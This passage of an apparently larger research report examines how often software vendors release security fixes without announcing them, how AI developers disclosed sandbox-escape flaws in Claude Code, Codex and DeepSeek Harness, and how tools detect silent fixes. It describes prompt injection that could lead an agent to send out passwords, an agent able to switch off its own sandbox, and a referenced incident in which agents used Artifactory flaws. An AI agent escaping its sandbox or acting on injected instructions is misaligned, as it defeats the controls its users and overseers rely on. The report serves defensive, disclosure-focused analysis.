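A flaw can be public without having a CVE. In the Snyk collection, 26 per cent of the flaws had an advisory but no CVE. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (2025) examined 250 GitHub advisories without a CVE. About 31 per cent duplicated another advisory, but the researchers found no valid reason for the missing CVE in the remaining 69 per cent. They concluded that maintainers prioritize releasing the fix and neglect the CVE process.

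Some flaws are visible only in a project's public list of bug reports. In *Beyond CVEs*, Simion, van der Horst and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to pick out 232 possible security problems reported in gRPC, software that lets programs on different machines communicate. An expert who administers CVE assignments judged that 52 of them could qualify for a CVE. None of the 52 was among the 11 gRPC flaws listed in the NVD. Most of the 52 would probably have a low severity score, and some of the reports may never have led to a fix.

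Wang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting "0-Day" Vulnerability*, looked for what they call secret patches, security fixes that vendors release without reporting the flaw to the CVE list or clearly describing it in the release notes. They found 12 in three related encryption libraries, OpenSSL, LibreSSL and BoringSSL. *PatchRNN* (2021), by some of the same researchers, reports 23 security fixes in versions of the NGINX web server whose documentation listed no security changes. These counts show that widely used projects have released secret patches, but not what share of security fixes is secret.

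Fixes that never reach a vulnerability database are the hardest to count. *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Identification on Data in the Wild* (Irsan, Widyasari et al., 2026) studied 784 hand-checked examples of such fixes from Java projects, dating from February 2021 to February 2024. The examples were collected by searching commit messages for security-related words, so the developers had been fairly open about fixing security flaws. The paper found that these fixes differed from those in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) in the wording of their commit messages and the types of flaw they fixed.

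Studies that start from flaws with an advisory or a CVE leave out every fix that nobody disclosed, so they probably underestimate how often fixes are released without being announced. The fixes they do include may also be unrepresentative.

*The Scrutiny Gradient* (Bommarito, 2026), an unfinished draft, avoids this problem by starting from code changes, but it has others. It identifies 23,122 changes with signs of security relevance in 22 components of Linux systems, and only 5.6 per cent of them cite a CVE. When reviewers checked 30 of the changes, fewer than half were relevant to security. The draft also counts a CVE only if the message accompanying the change cites it, and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, assign their CVEs after the fix. Only 352 kernel changes cited one, although the kernel project has assigned thousands since 2024.

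Newer evidence comes from Anthropic, an AI developer whose models search open-source software for flaws. Its disclosure dashboard shows that by 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 629. The findings had led to 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub advisories. Anthropic writes that some maintainers released a fix without an advisory, but doesn't say how many. The number can't be calculated from these totals, because one flaw can have both a CVE and a GitHub advisory, and some flaws may have received one before they were fixed.

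### Why the figures differ

Much of the variation comes from the choice of definition. The 499 cases in *Open or Sneaky?* are enough to produce three different rates.

| What counts as silent | Source | Share silent | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release notes exist but don't mention the fix | Imtiaz and colleagues | 15% of 363 | Ignores releases without notes |
| No release notes, or no mention of the fix | Imtiaz and colleagues | 38% of 499 | Every flaw eventually had an advisory |
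| No use of "security" or "vulnerability" in any notes | Imtiaz and colleagues | 60% of 499 | Includes notes that describe the flaw in other words |
| No link to vulnerability information in the code change | Hasan and colleagues | 43% of 832 | Every flaw eventually had a CVE |
| Message rated poor or very poor | Islam and Zacchiroli | 59% of 24,764 on GitHub | Some poor messages do identify the flaw |
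| No CVE cited in the message | Bommarito | 94% of 23,122 | Many of the changes weren't security fixes |

The first three rows are the most relevant for checking an incident account, because they cover release notes, which are what a vendor tells its customers. The other rows describe what someone reading the code would see, and outsiders usually can't read the code of closed-source products.

### Whether the rates have changed

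The newest studies don't show that developers have become more open about security fixes. For Maven packages, Imtiaz and colleagues found that release notes didn't mention the fix in 59 per cent of cases, while Hasan and colleagues put the silent share at 43 per cent. These figures are hard to compare because Imtiaz and colleagues examined release notes, while Hasan and colleagues examined code changes. Hasan and colleagues also took their CVEs from an earlier study's dataset, so the fixes are older than the paper.

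Islam and Zacchiroli's comparison is fairer because they rated old and new messages the same way. They rated 56 per cent of GitHub messages up to August 2022 as poor or very poor. Adding messages up to October 2025 raised the share to 59 per cent, which implies about 63 per cent for the newer messages alone.

The Linux kernel project became a CVE Numbering Authority on 13 February 2024. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) reports that it then began issuing about ten times as many CVEs for the kernel as other bodies had before. The project now assigns a CVE to every fix with a plausible security consequence, according to Beale's *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026). A study that counted every fix without a CVE as unannounced would therefore have shown a large drop in unannounced fixes in 2024, even though Beale found that the rate at which developers repaired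 code of a given age barely changed between 2019 and 2025.

Kernel developers made 8,283 fixes with CVEs in the first eleven months of 2026, compared with about 3,000 a year in 2024 and 2025. Other measures of bug fixing also rose, and Beale links the increase to the spread of AI tools. A burst of security fixes, like JFrog's in July and August, is therefore weaker evidence of an incident than it would have been a few years ago.

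### Silence without concealment

Developers sometimes fix a flaw without realising that it affects security. The delays in *Open or Sneaky?* are consistent with this. The median advisory came 13 days after the release when release notes mentioned the fix, and 161 days after when notes existed but omitted it. Imtiaz and colleagues suggest that people recognised the security problem only months later, although the 161-day median rests on just 44 releases. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026), which studies flaws with unusually long delays, describes a group that developers had patched an average of 331 days before anyone reported them. Of the 52 gRPC problems that might have deserved a CVE, maintainers had labelled only three as security-related.

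Some projects deliberately avoid separating security flaws from other bugs. Linux kernel developers have long treated security fixes as ordinary bug fixes, and before 2024 this left many of them without a CVE. The project still avoids deciding which bugs are serious, but it now issues CVEs for some bugs that may not be security flaws. Even so, the kernel's messages are relatively informative. Islam and Zacchiroli rated only 19 per cent of them as poor or very poor, compared with 77 per cent for Maven.

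Developers may also stay silent about a fix because they are following advice. Hasan and colleagues note that guidelines for coordinated disclosure recommend not mentioning the vulnerability in the code change, which in an open-source project is often public before users can install the new version. This deliberate silence ends with an announcement, but it can last for months. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) describes a flaw with CVE entries dating from December 2017 that stayed under embargo until 14 August 2018, when developers added the critical patches to Linux.

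Small fixes are easy to overlook as well. Beale found that the median kernel fix with a CVE changes seven lines of code. *Open or Sneaky?* found that the median release containing a security fix changed 134 lines, because maintainers usually bundled the fix with other work. Someone summarising such a release could leave out the fix without meaning to hide it.

### Deliberate silence and closed-source vendors

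Wang and colleagues suggest that vendors patch secretly to protect their reputations and to make development easier to manage. Imtiaz and colleagues say some maintainers may leave a fix out of the public notes and announce it privately. Neither study measured how often either explanation applies. Release notes don't show whether an omission was deliberate, so we can't tell how much of the rates above reflects deliberate omission.

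For closed-source software, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In a blog post, the security company Rapid7 (2022) says most major vendors were once notorious for silent patching. A researcher would report a flaw, hear nothing, and eventually find that the demonstration attack no longer worked. SecurityWeek's *Silent Patches Don't Stop Attackers* describes vendors that still publish no advisory or CVE because they think an explanation would help attackers. Neither of these opinion pieces gives a rate of silent patching.

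The rate is hard to calculate because it requires a list of all security fixes, including the silent ones. For open-source software, researchers can build an approximate list from code changes. For closed-source software, they would have to compare the installed files of successive versions and work out the purpose of each difference. Researchers who reported a flaw can test whether it has been fixed, but nobody outside the company can do this for a flaw the vendor found itself. If the vendor fixes such a flaw on its own servers, there may also be no new files to compare. It's therefore unclear whether closed-source vendors announce a larger or smaller share of their fixes than open-source projects do.

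### What outsiders can infer from silence

A silent fix is weak evidence that a company is hiding an incident. Suppose again that 10 fixes out of 10,000 follow from AI-agent incidents, and that all 10 are silent. If 43 per cent of the other 9,990 are also silent, about 4,300 fixes will be silent in total, and only 10 of those will follow from an incident. Learning that a fix was silent would therefore raise the probability of an incident from 0.1 per cent to about 0.23 per cent. The increase would be smaller if vendors announced some of the 10, as JFrog eventually did with the flaws that OpenAI's agents used.

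The absence of an announced fix is also weak evidence that nothing happened. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an agent exploited a flaw in a product and that the vendor has since fixed it, but then finds no security fix in the release notes. If vendors leave 43 per cent of such fixes unannounced, the probability falls only to about 30 per cent.

The 43 per cent in both examples comes from Maven packages, and the share for a commercial product like Artifactory could be quite different. The timing of the check also matters, because many advisories appear weeks after the release.

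## How do AI developers announce security fixes in their own products?

None of the studies of silent fixes reports how often AI developers make them, so the evidence about their agent products consists of individual cases. The four cases below involve flaws in Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and DeepSeek Harness, programs that let an AI model read files and run commands on a user's computer. Outside researchers or the developers found the flaws. None of the cases is an AI-agent security incident, and the published accounts don't report that anyone exploited the flaws.

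All four flaws were in sandboxes, which limit the files and network addresses that an agent's commands can reach. If an agent did escape through a flaw in one of these products, the developer would probably release the fix the same way it released these.

### A CVE for the library but not the product

Anthropic made Claude Code's network sandbox generally available on 20 October 2025. The sandbox passes outgoing traffic through a filter that blocks every address the user hasn't approved. The filtering code is in sandbox-runtime, a separate open-source library that Anthropic maintains.

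The first flaw affected users who had approved no addresses. The sandbox should have blocked every address for them, but it allowed them all. A developer raised the problem on GitHub on 18 November, and the security researcher Aonan Guan reported it to Anthropic three days later. Anthropic fixed the library on 24 November and Claude Code on 26 November. According to Guan, the release note for Claude Code described the change as a fix to "proxy DNS resolution" and did not mention security.

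The flaw received an identifier, CVE-2025-66479, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), dated 4 December, names only the library. Guan asked for a second identifier for Claude Code, but Anthropic refused because "the root cause is in the library", according to Lyons (2026), *Even Claude agrees*, in the news site The Register. Anthropic's reasoning is defensible, since there was only one error. However, someone searching the CVE list for "Claude Code" would not have found this entry. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* quotes Guan's complaint that teams relying on the setting "had no way to know the sandbox was effectively off".

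The low severity score made the flaw even easier to overlook. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it 1.8 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-66479* (2025). Guan considers this too low for a flaw that disabled the network restrictions entirely. The score may reflect how few people used that setting, but a company that reviews only high-severity flaws would have skipped this one.

GitLab's entry also gives incomplete credit, since it thanks the developer who raised the problem on GitHub but does not mention Guan. SecurityWeek likewise attributes the discovery to a researcher other than Guan, while Lyons writes that Guan found and reported both Claude Code flaws. According to Guan's timeline, two people found the flaw independently within days of each other, which reconciles these accounts.

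### The dispute over the second flaw

The second flaw let a program inside the sandbox make the filter approve an address it should have blocked. Guan warned that an attacker could combine it with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads. The agent might then run the attacker's code, which could send passwords or source code to any server on the internet. The flaw affected only users who had approved addresses with a wildcard, a pattern that covers many addresses.

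Guan reported the flaw on 3 April 2026 through HackerOne, the service that handles Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an internal finding. On 20 May, Guan published the research and made three main claims:

- The flaw was in Claude Code from the sandbox's general release in October 2025 until version 2.1.90, about five and a half months later.
- Anthropic had not issued a CVE or an advisory for it.
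- The release notes had not mentioned the fix.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its security team had found and fixed the flaw before Guan's report arrived. It published the fix on 27 March in a public commit (a saved code change) to the sandbox-runtime library, and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. A spokesperson told Lyons that "anyone can view" the commit.

Guan told Lyons that Anthropic's timeline was not in dispute, but complained that nobody had told users that the security setting they had chosen did not work. In its statements, Anthropic explained why it closed the report, but not why it published no advisory.

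An advisory would have prompted users to update, though that matters less for a program that updates itself. It would also have let them know that the sandbox had been unreliable for months, so they could check their logs and replace any exposed passwords. Guan advised affected users to treat the whole period as a possible leak. A public commit to a library is a poor way to reach those users, because most have no reason to read the library's code.

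Security agencies also depend on such notices. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, published its warning, *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026), on 21 May, one day after Guan's post but 51 days after the date Anthropic gives for the fix.

### What the commit and version history can settle

The public commit is good evidence that Anthropic had a fix before Guan reported the flaw. The date on a commit comes from a developer's computer and could be wrong, but Guan accepts the timeline. The commit also shows that the fix was public for about four days before it reached Claude Code users. During that time, an attacker who read the library's code could have learned of a flaw that was not yet fixed in Claude Code.

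The release notes support Guan's claim that Anthropic did not announce the fix. The entries for 2.1.89 and 2.1.90 in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), both dated 1 April, don't mention it. A copy saved in April has no entry for 2.1.88, the version in which Anthropic says it shipped the fix. *Inside Claude Code* reports that 2.1.88 accidentally included a file that exposed Claude Code's source code, so Anthropic removed that version from GitHub and from npm, the registry that distributes Claude Code. This is probably why the entry is missing.

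The original notes for 2.1.88 survive on NewReleases, a site that tracks new software versions. In that copy, Anthropic lists about 40 changes, including fixes for voice input and for text in Devanagari script, but does not mention the network sandbox. Without an outside copy, a reader could not tell whether Anthropic had announced the fix in notes that it later removed.

The history is less clear about when the flaw was fixed. The security company Penligent points out that Guan counts 2.1.89 among the vulnerable versions, while Anthropic says the fix was already in 2.1.88. Both can be right only if the fix was left out of 2.1.89. The notes can't resolve this, but someone who had kept both packages could test them. The discrepancy makes little difference to users because 2.1.89 and 2.1.90 came out on the same day.

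The commit and version history can't show who found the flaw first. Guan might have found it before 27 March and reported it later. Anthropic might have found it itself, as it says, or learned of it from someone else. The commit would look the same in each case, and the evidence to tell them apart is in private notes and bug reports.

Anthropic publishes better evidence of this kind for flaws it finds in other people's software. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* describes a public list of hashes, short codes computed from the details of each finding. Anthropic can publish a hash while the details are secret. Once it reveals them, anyone can recompute the hash to check that they haven't changed. A dated hash for the Claude Code flaw could have shown that Anthropic knew about the flaw by that date, but not that it was the first to find it.

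### Fixes that Anthropic did announce

Anthropic does disclose some of its security fixes. The notes for 2.1.90 omitted the sandbox fix but described several improvements to permission checks in the tool that runs Windows commands. On 9 April, the notes for 2.1.98 described a permission bypass that could let an attacker run code. In the next day's notes, Anthropic called another flaw a "vulnerability", and on 17 April it labelled three changes "Security".

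The labelling was inconsistent, however. The notes of 17 April also listed a fix for commands that ran outside the sandbox without asking permission, but it had no security label and appeared among fixes for display problems. A reader who searched for the word "security" would have missed it.

Claude Code has also had CVEs of its own for sandbox escapes. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) has records for two of them, CVE-2026-25725, published on 6 February, and CVE-2026-39861, published on 21 April. The first record lists Claude Code as the affected product and 2.1.2 as the fixed version, and links to an advisory from Anthropic. Both were published before Guan's post, so Anthropic was willing to publish some advisories about this sandbox.

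Anthropic may assign an identifier to whichever component contains the error. This would explain the first network flaw but not the second, which received no identifier even for the library. Anthropic may also be less likely to publish an advisory when its own staff find a flaw, because no outside researcher is waiting for credit. The public records don't show whether either explanation is correct.

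GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) reproduces a more recent advisory, dated 24 July, about another sandbox escape in Claude Code. It includes the affected versions, a credit to the person who reported the flaw and a link to the fixed release, 2.1.163. Users with automatic updates already have the fix, according to the advisory. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.187 to v2.1.191 Major Updates* (2026) dates the later version 2.1.187 to 23 June, so the fix was probably public at least a month before the advisory.

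### OpenAI Codex and DeepSeek Harness

OpenAI and the finder of a flaw in Codex disagreed about whether there was anything to announce. TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which reports flaws to vendors on behalf of researchers, published the dated exchange in *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026). The flaw (ZDI-26-305) could let code escape the sandbox if a user had Codex process a malicious repository.

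ZDI reported the flaw on 24 February 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report the next day, asked for clarification in March and said on 6 April that it could reproduce the behaviour. On 13 April it rejected the report as outside the scope of its bug bounty programme. ZDI replied that it did not want a reward and asked when OpenAI would release a fix. OpenAI said the flaw was not in the default Codex product. ZDI published its advisory on 28 April, 63 days after the first report, listing no fix and advising users to restrict their use of Codex.

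A bounty programme's scope determines which reports earn money, so a flaw outside that scope can still be real. OpenAI's second reason was more relevant, because a flaw in an optional feature affects fewer people. But those people still need to know about it, and in this case they learned from ZDI. This account of the exchange comes from ZDI's own summary, which may omit some of OpenAI's reasoning. ZDI's "0Day" label means that the flaw was published without a fix, and doesn't imply that anyone had exploited it.

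DeepSeek Harness is an open-source program that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in August 2026. Researchers at OX Security found that an agent could switch off its own sandbox. OX Security's *CVE-2026-82533* states that they reported the flaw to VulnCheck, a security company that can assign CVE identifiers, on 24 August. DeepSeek released a fixed version three days later.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-82533* (2026) lists VulnCheck as the body that assigned the flaw's CVE identifier, so the CVE isn't evidence that DeepSeek is open about its fixes. VulnCheck reserved the identifier on 29 August, two days after the fix, and published the record on 8 September. Treating the reserved date as the date DeepSeek learned of the flaw would wrongly place that discovery after the fix.

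The table shows how long users waited for a security notice in each case.

| Flaw | Fix reached the product | Security notice | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first flaw | 26 November 2025 | CVE entry for the library, 4 December | 8 days |
| Claude Code, second flaw | 31 March 2026, according to Anthropic | Guan's post, 20 May | 50 days |
| OpenAI Codex | None listed when ZDI published | ZDI's advisory, 28 April 2026 | Notice came first |
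| DeepSeek Harness | 27 August 2026 | VulnCheck's CVE record, 8 September | 12 days |

### Disclosure policies

Anthropic has separate policies for flaws in its own products and in other people's. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy covers flaws it finds in open-source software and in closed-source software it has permission to test. Outside reports about Anthropic's products generally fall under its Responsible Disclosure Policy. The public dashboard of findings is part of the coordinated disclosure policy. Guan's complaint about missing advisories also applies to some maintainers on that dashboard, as Anthropic notes.

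Anthropic had already published similar advisories in February and April, so its July advisory for Claude Code isn't evidence that the dispute led to a new policy. A clearer change is that Anthropic has explained more about how its sandboxes work. On 30 May, Willison (2026) linked to a new overview from Anthropic that included risks the company had missed. The overview is useful background, but users still need a notice that gives the affected versions.

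By November 2026, Anthropic had also changed the layout of its release notes, grouping longer notes under headings such as "Added" and "Changed" and collapsing long lists of bug fixes (Anthropic, 2026). The new layout is easier to skim, but security fixes are still hard to find. Stricter permission checks, for example, appear under "Changed" alongside design advice and menu wording.

In the OpenAI and DeepSeek cases, others handled disclosure when the developer had not published a notice. These cases don't establish either company's general rule for issuing CVEs or advisories.

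### How reliable the notes are

Release notes that describe a security fix are good evidence that an AI developer changed something for security reasons. As with other software, notes that don't mention one are much weaker evidence that no security fix was made. For example, Anthropic repaired two flaws in the same network sandbox within about four months, and a customer reading the release notes would not have recognised either repair as a security fix.

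Some releases have almost no description. According to Classmethod, the entire entry for version 2.1.190, released in June, is "Bug fixes and reliability improvements". Others have no entry. Version numbers are missing too often for a gap to be suspicious. In the April copy of Anthropic's changelog, nine of the 32 version numbers from 2.1.83 to 2.1.114 are absent. Some of these were probably never released, as Classmethod found for the later versions 2.1.188 and 2.1.189. But one of the nine, 2.1.100, must have existed in some form, because a later entry refers to a bug introduced in it.

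Four cases can't show how often AI developers fix security flaws without announcing them. The two silent fixes in Claude Code became known because a researcher had studied the sandbox and was willing to complain publicly. The security company Corgea lists 27 advisories for Claude Code on its page *@anthropic-ai/claude-code*. If the two network flaws fixed silently were the only ones without a Claude Code advisory, they would be about 7 per cent of the 29 known flaws. Any undiscovered silent fixes would raise that share.

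The cases also can't show whether AI developers are less open than other software companies, because there is no comparable figure for those companies. Almost all the evidence here about release notes comes from Claude Code, which may have attracted more scrutiny than its competitors.

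## Can outsiders recognise an unannounced security fix from the code?

Anthropic's fix for the second Claude Code flaw was public for about four days before it reached users, so anyone who read the code in that time might have recognised it as a security fix. Researchers have built many tools to recognise such fixes automatically. The tools find some unannounced fixes but miss many, and where fixes are rare, most of the changes they flag may be unrelated to security.

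Most of these tools are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort items into groups. Researchers collect code changes that fixed known vulnerabilities and others that apparently didn't, train the classifier on part of the collection and test it on the rest. Besides precision and recall, they often report the false-positive rate, the share of ordinary changes that a tool wrongly flags. They also report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 and is close to zero if either of them is.

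### Commit messages

The message a developer writes to accompany a code change is the easiest evidence to use. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026) measured how much classifiers depend on this message. They combined 20 existing collections of code changes and trained 270 models to recognise security fixes. In one experiment, they trained CodeBERT, a small language model for code, on the messages alone, on the code alone and on both.

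In the table, "familiar" means that the training data included other changes from the same projects. The last two columns show the share of fixes the model missed when it was allowed to wrongly flag at most 0.5 per cent of ordinary changes.

| What the model read | F1, familiar projects | F1, unseen projects | Missed, familiar projects | Missed, unseen projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message and code | 0.88 | 0.76 | 39% | 69% |
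| Message only | 0.86 | 0.77 | 47% | 67% |
| Code only | 0.64 | 0.53 | 85% | 99% |

The model did almost as well with the commit message alone as with all the information. Even a simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.79 on messages from familiar projects. A tool that reads commit messages can therefore score highly even if it is poor at recognising a fix from the code.

These scores are also partly circular. The people who built several of the collections found security fixes by searching messages for keywords or CVE numbers, so a model that learns the same words is partly repeating their search. Developers who fix a flaw silently tend to leave those words out. *VFCFinder* (Dunlap, Enck and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of CKEditor4, a text editor for web pages. Its developers fixed a flaw that could let an attacker run JavaScript, and the entire commit message was "Code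 refactoring."

### The changed code

If the commit message reveals nothing, a classifier has to rely on the code. *Finding A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhou, Pacheco and colleagues, 2021) introduced VulFixMiner, which uses CodeBERT to turn the added and removed lines into numbers, then calculates from them how likely the change is to be a security fix.

The test of VulFixMiner was more realistic than most. It covered 143,989 changes from 52 Java and Python projects that were not in the training data, and only 495 of the changes, about one in 290, were labelled as security fixes. Given a random fix and a random other change, VulFixMiner scored the fix higher 81 per cent of the time for Java and 73 per cent for Python. A reviewer who followed its ranking and read 5 per cent of the changed lines would have found 61 per cent of the Java fixes and 32 per cent of the Python ones. The test excluded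 unusually large changes and projects with only one known fix, so unfiltered data would probably be harder.

Zhou and colleagues chose not to report precision and recall, because both depend on the score at which the tool flags a change. At one cut-off, VulFixMiner flagged 577 changes that the dataset did not list as fixes. Six security experts examined 82 of them and judged that 29 fixed vulnerabilities. If that sample is representative, about 200 of the 577 were real fixes. This is good evidence that the tool can find unreported fixes. It also means that the list of 495 fixes was far from complete, so nobody knows what share of all fixes VulFixMiner found.

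VulFixMiner did much worse in a later comparison. *VFDelta* (2024) tested several code-only tools on changes made after those in the training data. VulFixMiner's F1 score was 0.053, so its precision or its recall was no higher than about 5 per cent. The paper's own tool had the best score, 0.199. It caught a silent fix to an Apache project on 24 November 2022, 19 days before the flaw appeared in the NVD. Code-only tools can therefore recognise a fix early, but not reliably.

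*GraphSPD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) represents the old and new code as a graph, with links showing how one statement affects another, to give the classifier more information about what the code does. On PatchDB, a widely used collection of changes to C and C++ programs, its precision was 77 per cent, its recall 43.5 per cent and its false-positive rate 5 per cent. On a second collection, precision fell to 64 per cent and the false-positive rate rose to 19 per cent.

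The researchers then ran GraphSPD on nearly 4,000 recent changes to four projects that were not in its training data and checked every change it flagged.

| Project | Changes flagged | Confirmed as security fixes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGINX | 27 | 21 | 78% |
| Xen | 29 | 16 | 55% |
| OpenSSL | 68 | 45 | 66% |
| ImageMagick | 13 | 6 | 46% |

The precision is good, although the reviewers counted any fix for a recognised type of weakness, however hard that weakness would be to trigger. They didn't check the changes that GraphSPD did not flag, so its recall on these projects is unknown. In a separate test on 368 fixes for known CVEs, it found only 53, or 14 per cent.

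GraphSPD's recall also depended heavily on the type of flaw. On PatchDB it found 71 per cent of fixes for resource leaks, but only 15 per cent for improper authentication and 6 per cent for improper input validation. Developers often fix the last two types by adding a condition to the code, which is also how they add many ordinary features. Fixes like those in the July 2026 incident may therefore be hard to spot, because the token flaw in Artifactory was an error in checking a signature, which is closer to an authentication problem than to a resource leak.

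### Messages, code and bug reports together

Some tools combine several kinds of evidence. *Learning to Catch Security Patches* reported precision above 90 per cent and recall above 80 per cent on a benchmark in 2020. *PatchRNN*, which uses both the commit message and the code, found 10 of the 23 unannounced security fixes in its NGINX sample, with no false alarms. This is useful evidence about real silent fixes, but it covers only three releases of one program.

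In *Vulnerability Identification by Harnessing Inter-connected Multi-Source Information*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) also used public bug reports. Their tool, VPFinder, achieved an F1 score of 0.941 on a dataset they assembled from earlier collections, compared with 0.88 for the best previous tool. On data from openEuler, a Linux-based operating system, they claim promising performance for only some of the tool's components.

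One example shows why bug reports help. A developer of the image program ffjpeg fixed a memory flaw by changing the order of a multiplication. The commit message was only "fix issue #23", and earlier tools classified the change as a routine bug fix or a style change. But the bug report made it clear that the change affected security, because an attacker could crash the program with a malicious image.

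But a public bug report that describes an attack is a form of disclosure. If a developer learns of a flaw privately, as JFrog did from OpenAI on 6 July, there may be no such report. VPFinder's score is therefore a poor guide to how well a tool would recognise a fix that followed a private warning.

### Traces of the development process

A fix can also stand out because it lacks a public discussion. Linux developers normally discuss changes on public mailing lists before adding them to the code, but handle many security flaws in private. *The Sound of Silence* tested whether this difference reveals security fixes by comparing 30,396 Linux changes from 2019 with seven months of messages from about 200 public lists. It found no matching discussion for 1,240 changes.

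Researchers examined the changes that had no public discussion by hand and contacted the developers. They identified 29 changes that fixed 12 vulnerabilities, four of which had no CVE, so about 2 per cent of the changes they examined were security fixes.

In some of the remaining cases, the matching software had missed a discussion, or the discussion had begun before the researchers started collecting messages. Others were reversals of earlier changes, which developers often don't post. The researchers also asked 18 developers why they had bypassed the public lists for ordinary changes. All 14 who replied confirmed that they had done so, one of them 40 times, and they typically said they had forgotten to post the change.

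The method's recall is unknown, because nobody outside the private lists can count the fixes discussed there. The method also misses any flaw that developers discussed publicly, and it works only for projects that normally hold such discussions in public. A missing discussion is the closest evidence in these studies that developers were keeping something confidential, but it usually had an innocent explanation. Even when it did indicate a security fix, it was not evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

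### Finding the fix for a known flaw

Recognising a fix is much easier when someone has already announced the flaw. VFCFinder starts from a security advisory and looks for the code change that fixed the flaw. This is useful because 63 per cent of the advisories in GitHub's database had no link to a fix at the time of the study. The tool ranked the correct change first for 80 per cent of advisories and in the top five for 96.6 per cent. For the CKEditor4 flaw, it ranked the change labelled "Code refactoring" third out of 78.

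Dunlap and colleagues also used VFCFinder to fill in more than 300 missing links, and GitHub's security team accepted them all. But such tools can do much worse on new data. An earlier one, VCMatch, ranked the correct change first 88.9 per cent of the time in its original tests on ten projects and only 44 per cent on VFCFinder's broader dataset.

*Favia* (Storhaug, Sun and Li, 2026) gave a similar task to an AI agent, which receives a published CVE and a short list of candidate changes, then explores the project's code to decide which fixed the flaw. The dataset contained over 8 million changes from 3,708 repositories. Favia's recall was as high as 98 per cent, and its precision was up to 92 per cent higher than that of earlier tools based on language models.

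Researchers often test these tools on a known fix mixed with randomly chosen changes, most of which look nothing like it. When Storhaug and colleagues did this in the same study, F1 scores were up to 95 per cent higher than when the tools had to pick the fix from all the changes in a repository. In a real project, the wrong changes can closely resemble the fix. For example, two changes to the database library POMM both alter how it handles special characters in data, but only one fixed the flaw described in the CVE. More than 85 per cent of the agent's errors came from superficial similarities like this or from misunderstanding the cause of the flaw.

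These tools could help an outsider corroborate an account of an incident. If a developer named an open-source product and described the flaw, an outsider could find the probable fix and check whether the code matched the description. But both tools need a published flaw to start from, so they can't detect an incident that nobody has announced.

### Larger language models

Language models have improved greatly since VulFixMiner, and several recent studies use them to look for security fixes that have no advisory. *CommitShield* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with conventional code analysis. The researchers report that this raised recall by 74 to 77 per cent over earlier methods on a dataset they built.

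*From LLMs to Agents* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared several models on PatchDB. An agent based on GPT-4o had a precision of 86 per cent and a false-positive rate of 14.4 per cent. These figures imply that at least 47 per cent of the test changes were security fixes, and more if the agent missed any. Security fixes make up a far smaller share of the changes in a real project, so the agent's precision would be far lower there.

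The agent had the lowest false-positive rate of the methods that Han and colleagues tested, but another method had the best overall results. That method gave the model extra information about each change, including any CVE number. A CVE number strongly suggests that a change is a security fix, so including it nearly gave the model the answer. An outsider looking at an unannounced fix would have no CVE number to provide.

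Loose and colleagues removed such clues by giving their models only the code, with comments deleted, and testing them on unseen projects. The largest model they trained, Qwen3-Coder-Next (80 billion parameters), reached an F1 score of 0.73 on fixes linked to CVEs, well ahead of the small models. GLM-4.7 (355 billion parameters), which they used without further training, scored 0.61. But at a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent, Qwen3-Coder-Next missed 80 per cent of the fixes, and every other code-only model they trained missed at least as many.

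The researchers also gave the models more of the surrounding code, but this didn't reliably help. In a sample of the CVE-linked fixes that Qwen3-Coder-Next missed, 54 per cent had no decisive sign of a security fix in the changed lines. A human expert needs to know how the rest of the program works and what an attacker can control. Finding this out took up most of the researchers' time when they checked changes by hand.

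Today's strongest models may do much better, but public data is a poor way to test them. When Loose and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.7 only the changed code, it repeatedly replied with the correct CVE number or commit identifier, without searching the web. It had evidently seen the fixes or descriptions of them during training. A high score on old fixes could therefore overstate how well a model recognises new ones, which it can't have seen in training. Loose and colleagues could not run a clean test of GLM-4.7 because their CVE-linked data contained only 18 fixes newer than the model's training data.

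Some of the labels are also wrong. Security experts checked 200 changes from the combined collections. They agreed with 91 per cent of the labels for fixes that had a CVE, but judged that only 29 per cent of the supposed fixes without one addressed a flaw that someone could realistically exploit. That figure rose to 67 per cent when they included changes that merely resembled security fixes. About 8 per cent of the supposedly ordinary changes were also mislabelled, so some of a tool's apparent false alarms are correct, as with VulFixMiner.

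Unannounced fixes usually have no CVE, at least at first, so the data is least reliable for the fixes an outsider would want to find. Loose and colleagues warn that silent fixes probably differ from publicised ones, and that good results on CVE-linked fixes don't show that a tool can detect silent ones. Irsan and colleagues found such differences in the Java fixes they studied.

### When fixes are rare

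High precision is hard to achieve when fixes are rare, as it is with rare incidents. Suppose 100 of 10,000 code changes are security fixes, and a tool has a recall of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. It flags 80 of the fixes, but also 495 of the 9,900 other changes. Its precision is about 14 per cent, so a reviewer would have to examine roughly seven flagged changes to find one fix.

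The next table applies the rates from three of the studies to the same 10,000 changes. The results are calculations that assume each tool's recall and false-positive rate would stay the same.

| Tool | Fixes flagged | Other changes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tool | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| GraphSPD, with its PatchDB rates | 44 | 500 | 8% |
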